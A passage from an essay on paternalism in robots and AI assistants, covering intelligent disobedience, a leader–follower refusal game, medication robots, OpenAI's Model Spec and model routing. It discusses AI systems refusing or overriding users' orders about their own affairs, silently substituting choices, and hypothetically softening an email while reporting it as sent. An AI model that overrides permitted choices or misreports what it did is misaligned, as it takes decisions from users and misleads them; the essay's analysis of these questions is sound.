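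*Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) also includes examples without immediate danger. In one, a wheelchair brakes on a congested road while its user keeps pressing the accelerator. In another, where safety isn't at issue, an intelligent cane directs its user away from a blocked route. The cane seems harmless because its user would want to know about the blockage and can ignore the advice, whereas the wheelchair's user can't ignore the brakes.

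That paper compares intelligent disobedience with "AI rebel agents", Alexandra Coman and David Aha's broader term for machines that refuse goals or oppose what others are doing. A rebel agent might act for its own ends, for example by detouring to refuel. Mirsky and Stone count only altruistic refusals as intelligent disobedience in assistive robots. This excludes selfish machines but not paternalistic ones, which by definition act for the person's good. Coman and Aha also include a stage for what happens after the rebellion, which the five steps lack. Someone whose wheelchair has just braked needs that stage because they will want to know why it stopped and how to get it moving again.

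Mirsky's 2025 paper adds a scale of autonomy, adapted from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, and gives an example of disobedience at each level:

| Level | What the machine may do | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follow a fixed routine | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor (this only looks like disobedience) |
| 1 | Support what a person does | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
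| 2 | Handle some tasks alone | A robotic vacuum refuses to go on cleaning because a small animal is in its path |
| 3 | Act alone in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a human surgeon's suturing when it detects bleeding |
| 4 | Act alone within constraints | A warehouse robot enters a restricted zone in an emergency |
| 5 | Act alone in all conditions | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its original mission |

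A guide dog that refuses to cross is at level 2, and one that pulls its handler round an obstacle is at level 3. Most of the machines in the table protect somebody other than the person giving the order, so they aren't much help in understanding paternalism. The exception is the grammar checker, which may be the most paternalistic machine on the list even though it is near the bottom of the scale. Its user saw the suggestion and rejected it. Mirsky's description of level 1 leaves that decision to the user, so the example seems to contradict it. How much a machine can do alone is evidently a poor guide to how much it interferes.

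Mirsky proposes limits, saying researchers should start with settings where the machine and the person fully share their objectives, define clearly where the machine may act alone, and leave ultimate control with its human designers. Leaving control with the designers protects the public from a runaway machine, but it doesn't protect the user from the designers.

### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

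Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model the guide dog's situation as a game between a leader, who gives orders, and a follower, who obeys or refuses them. Each order, if obeyed, would reach the leader's goal, harm the leader, or do neither. The follower can tell which of these an order would do. The leader can recognise an order that would reach the goal but can't tell harmful orders from harmless ones that wouldn't reach it. If the follower refuses, nothing changes and the leader gives another order. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or comes to harm.

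| The leader's order | If the follower obeys | If the follower refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | Leader +1, follower 0 | Leader 0, follower −1 |
| Harms the leader | Leader −1, follower −1 | Leader 0, follower +1 |
| Does neither | Leader 0, follower 0 | Leader 0, follower −1 |

In a single round, the follower does best by refusing harmful orders and obeying all others. The leader can predict this, so they order the goal whenever it is available, and they get it. The leader loses nothing even though the follower has the final say over every action.

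The follower gains a point only when it blocks a harmful order, and gets nothing when the leader succeeds. Hornig and Mirsky see this as an advantage, because a designer can build a follower that protects safety without knowing the leader's goal. But it also means that the follower benefits from danger. In longer games, the pair can enter what they call a safety trap, a set of situations in which no order reaches the goal and no safe order leads out. The leader stays there forever, and the follower collects a point for each harmful order it blocks.

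Hornig and Mirsky argue that the leader can avoid traps by insisting. The follower loses a point for every refusal to go to the goal, and the leader can repeat the order as often as they like, so the follower gives in. They conclude that the best play reaches the goal whenever a safe path to it exists.

That seems right when the goal is one step away, because the leader then knows which order to insist on. It is less clear when the goal is further away. Suppose the leader is a handler two moves from a café. Turning left leads to the café door, and turning right leads into a courtyard with an open cellar hatch and a gate that locks behind them. Neither turn is harmful in itself, and the handler can't tell which is which. A follower that refuses to turn left loses one point, but the handler has no reason to insist, since a refusal normally means danger. If the handler then tries the right turn,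 the follower can spend the rest of the game keeping them out of the cellar. When half of the handler's orders in the courtyard lead towards the hatch, the follower makes up its lost point in two rounds, on average, and gains from then on.

A designer could remove this incentive by giving no reward for a successful block and keeping both penalties. The follower would still refuse harmful orders, because it would lose a point by obeying one but not by refusing, but it would gain nothing from a courtyard full of hazards.

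Hornig and Mirsky point out that traps are more dangerous with real machines because they make mistakes. If half of all orders are harmful and the follower misses one in every hundred harmful orders, the handler has about a 63% chance of falling into the cellar within 200 rounds.

The coffee drinker doesn't fit into this game. Hornig and Mirsky sort the orders so that none can both reach the leader's goal and harm the leader, but coffee at five o'clock does some of both. Their leader also gives harmful orders only when they don't recognise the harm. A handler who was told that a car was coming would stop, whereas the coffee drinker has been told about the lost sleep and still wants the coffee. A designer could make the case fit by classing coffee as harmful. But the follower would then earn a point every time it refused, so a coffee drinker who persisted, as a handler does to get to the café,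 would only earn the robot more points for refusing.

### When the person knows the risk

Care robots will often face people who know the risk. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) applies the five steps to a robot in a care home for older people, where some residents will fully understand what happens if they skip a pill.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, designed a robot that reminds people to take their medication. A doctor tells it when each dose is due, how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, and how much benefit the person would lose. When someone refuses, the robot weighs the refusal against the growing harm and the fading benefit. It may accept the refusal for now, remind them later, or eventually alert a carer.

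In a simplified version with invented numbers, the robot gives a refusal a weight of 1, and the harm from a missed heart pill rises steadily from 0 to 2 over eight hours. The robot alerts the carer after four hours, when the harm equals the weight of the refusal. If the harm from a missed vitamin tablet never exceeds 0.8, the robot never alerts anyone.

This is an override penalty in another form, so a large enough harm always outweighs the refusal. The design is more acceptable because the robot's strongest response, telling somebody, is fairly mild. It never hides the pill in the person's food. How mild an alert is depends on who receives it. Alerting a nurse the person chose is very different from alerting a son whose monitoring they have already turned down, as María did.

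Tom Sorell and Heather Draper rank the values differently in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014). They argue that for frail older people who can still make their own decisions, designers should put autonomy above a care robot's other purposes, such as safety. On that ranking, a competent person who refuses a pill could presumably also tell the robot not to tell anyone.

The two approaches conflict less if the robot distinguishes a refusal from silence. Someone who says "I'm not taking that today" has made a decision, whereas someone who doesn't respond to three reminders may have forgotten, fallen asleep or collapsed. Alerting a carer to that silence doesn't override a decision the person has made. The Andersons' rising scale works well for silence. Sorell and Draper's ranking seems better for a clear refusal by someone who understands the consequences, although the robot would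 need a way to recognise when someone refuses because they are confused.

### The published rules of current assistants

Chatbots and software agents already receive orders about people's own affairs on a very large scale, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should treat those orders. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company chose a chain of command. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If it trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions for an enormous number of people. A user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should therefore get one without having to justify the idea.

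The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules (OpenAI, 2025) sorts instructions into five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody outside the company can override the first two. At the same level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one, so a user's order for coffee on Tuesday would override their request on Monday to be refused it. The rules resemble a constraint of obedience with a list of exceptions, and the company put as many defaults as it could at the lowest level to "avoid being paternalistic".

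That version lets the assistant set aside an instruction it suspects is mistaken, and this exception could defeat the rule. The exception is sensible for a typing error or a reference to the wrong file. But the robot that brings tea also suspects a mistake, and it has a calculation to support its suspicion.

The revision of 29 October 2026 deals with this more directly. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the revision as saying that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". If someone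 is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made".

This comes close to rejecting the 2017 robot, which acts on its best prediction of what the person would order if they never made mistakes. OpenAI lets the model use the same prediction, but only to decide what to mention to the user. Even if the model is right that the user will regret the email, it has to send it if they say so.

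Mowshowitz finds many of the revised document's new examples too easy to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI moved its rules on side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now explicitly set them aside. Under these rules, a model prefers reversible actions and tells the user about consequences they may not expect. The change removes one ground for overruling people. He contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier for users to predict and check. A model with good character might handle unforeseen cases better, but users then have to trust its judgement about when to obey.

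### The dispute over switched models

In late September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that some of their messages were being answered by a different model than the one they had selected. OpenAI was sending sensitive and emotional messages to models it thought would handle them more safely. Many users objected that the company was treating adults as though they couldn't choose for themselves.

This was a substitution, like tea for coffee. The user had chosen a model, and the system replaced it, message by message, partly for the user's own good. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give acute distress as an example of what triggers a switch. They also explain that ChatGPT tells users which model is active when they ask, so someone who didn't think to ask might never find out.

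The case for switching is much stronger than the case for tea. A person in acute distress may be unable to weigh a decision properly, and a bad answer could contribute to a suicide. But the router infers distress from messages, and someone can write about grief or write a sad short story without being in danger. A visible notice with a button to switch back would have let most of these people correct the mistake. The button would also have weakened the protection for someone in real danger, and it isn't obvious how a designer should weigh the two.

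OpenAI continued to switch models for these messages, but on 3 October 2025 it began sending them to an updated version of GPT-5 Instant, one of its faster models, instead of a slower reasoning model, so that people would get help sooner. Later that month it extended the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. It also added a root-level section on users' ties to the real world, which discourages language that could lead to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o, a popular older model, from ChatGPT.

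The root-level section goes further than the switching did. Users can't override anything at that level, so even a competent adult who understands the risks and wants an emotionally close AI companion can't waive the protection. If the purpose is that adult's own good, this is hard paternalism, though a mild kind, since they can still use another company's product. Some of OpenAI's restrictions may have a different purpose. The 2025 document lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its three goals, and a company that refuses for that reason isn't being paternalistic, even if it looks that way.

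### How do the models actually behave?

Published rules are only a target. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its rules, partly because training lags behind revisions and can never cover every situation.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, tested assistants from several companies on six kinds of behaviour that support people's agency, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and not manipulating the user's values. Support was low to moderate overall and varied a good deal between companies. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, a serious weakness that a single score for "respecting agency" would have hidden. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so the scores are out of date, but newer models may not do better, because the more capable models in the study were not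 consistently more supportive.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own tests, which use a small number of example scenarios to cover as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible. OpenAI reports broad improvement from one model to the next. Part of this improvement arises because older models are tested against newer rules, but OpenAI considers that effect small. The tests date from March 2026, seven months before the company added its warning about substituting the model's judgement for the user's.

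Neither set of tests quite measures what the paternalism objection is about. A test that did would need pairs of cases in which a user gives an unwise order about their own affairs, hears a relevant warning and repeats the order. The tester would record how often the assistant carries out the repeated order in full, and how often it refuses, carries out a weaker version or does something else without saying so. Weaker versions would be the hardest to detect, since an assistant could soften the angry email, send it and report only that it had been sent.

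### Four possible exceptions

Guide dogs, care robots and chatbots together suggest four reasons why a generally obedient machine might still refuse an order about the person's own affairs.

| Ground for refusing | What the robot must judge | How the exception can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Whether the person lacks a fact that would change the order | The robot takes disagreement as proof that the person hasn't understood |
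| Incapacity | Whether the person can understand and weigh the decision | The robot takes an unwise order as evidence of incapacity |
| Irreversible harm | How likely and how bad the harm is, by the person's own standards | Almost every choice closes something off for good |
| Emergency | Whether the harm will happen before the person can respond to a warning | The robot leaves its warning so late that no time remains |

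Ignorance is the easiest of these to contain, because the robot can usually end it by speaking. If the robot can state the missing fact, such as "There's a car coming" or "That isn't decaf", it should do so and then do as it is told. If it can't name a fact and thinks only that the person hasn't appreciated how much sleep matters, it disagrees with them but has no information to give them. As in Mill's bridge example, the robot may interfere only until the person knows the relevant fact.

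Incapacity lasts longer and is much harder for a machine to assess. English law limits findings of incapacity by requiring evidence other than the unwise decision itself. Such evidence is hard to get for software like the ChatGPT router, which has only the conversation to go on, so the same words are both the request and the evidence about the person making it. A home robot may have better evidence, such as slurred speech or the same question five times in an hour. But it would then be monitoring its owner for signs of decline, and many owners would object to that more than to being refused a cup of coffee.

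An exception for irreversible harm would cover many ordinary orders. Nobody can get back a lost night's sleep. Selling a house, having a child and resigning from a job are all hard to undo, and they are among the decisions that people most want to make for themselves. The exception has to require that the harm is grave as well as permanent. Even then it would cover Bob's refusal of the feeding tube, so grave and permanent harm can't be a sufficient reason to disobey.

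Of the reasons a robot might have for refusing an order, an emergency is the easiest for other people to check afterwards, since a recording would show whether there was time to speak. An emergency also limits how long the robot may interfere. A guide dog holds its handler back only until the car has passed. A robot that kept refusing after the road was clear would need another justification.

The case of the guide dog at the kerb meets three of the conditions at once. The handler doesn't know about the car, the harm would be grave and permanent, and there is no time to discuss it. A designer could require all three, letting the robot block an order only when the person is unaware of the danger or unable to decide, the harm would be grave and permanent, and it would happen before the robot could get an answer. The robot could then stop its handler from walking into traffic, but it couldn't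 withhold the coffee, force treatment on Bob, or refuse Emma her whisky while she has the capacity to choose it.

The combination has an uncomfortable result in Grill's version of the bridge, where the person has slightly misjudged its strength. The robot could explain the error, but if the person listened, disagreed and walked on, the rule would require the robot to let them go, probably to their death. A designer who can't accept that will want a further exception for near-certain death from a mistake about physical facts. I think that exception is defensible, but it needs tight wording, because whenever the two disagree about the facts, the robot will judge that the person is mistaken.

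Robots will also raise many false alarms when harmful orders are rare. Suppose someone gives a robot 20 orders a day, one order in 10,000 would cause grave and permanent harm, and the robot recognises 99% of harmful orders but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In about 16 months, the person gives 10,000 orders. The robot will almost certainly flag the harmful one, along with about 100 harmless ones. If it blocks everything it flags, about 99 out of every 100 refusals will be errors, even though it judges 99% of orders correctly. The guide dog avoids this problem because it works in a narrow setting where dangerous orders are fairly common and a car is easy to recognise.

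### Warning, delaying and declining to help

The same false alarms do much less damage if the robot only warns the person. A hundred five-second warnings take about eight minutes in total over the 16 months, and the person still decides every time. So a robot can reasonably warn on weak evidence that would never justify a refusal. OpenAI's treatment of the angry email follows this pattern, since a chance of regret is enough reason to mention it. A warning doesn't help someone who can't take it in, or someone who knows the danger and can't resist.

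A short delay can help that person. An email program that holds each message for a minute before sending it gives the sender time to cool down, and a medication robot that waits an hour before repeating a reminder gives someone time to change their mind. Delay works badly when timing matters to the person. Ten minutes hardly matters for coffee, but it could make someone miss the last train ticket or wait in pain for a tablet. If the robot can extend the delay whenever it still disapproves, it is refusing the order without saying so. The delay should be a fixed length, as with the ten-minute wait for coffee, and the person should be able to turn it off when they are calm.

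Declining to help is a stronger response. If a chatbot won't draft a resignation letter, its user loses half an hour, but when someone depends on a machine, as Emma does, its refusal can stop them from doing what they want. A wheelchair's refusal therefore needs a stronger justification than a chatbot's.

A robot that declines an order should also do so openly, so that the person can look for help elsewhere, and it should give the real reason. Suppose a manufacturer has told the robot not to pour whisky because the company fears a lawsuit. If the robot says "I'm worried about your health", that reason is false, and it may lead Emma to argue about her health when nothing she says about it could change the answer.
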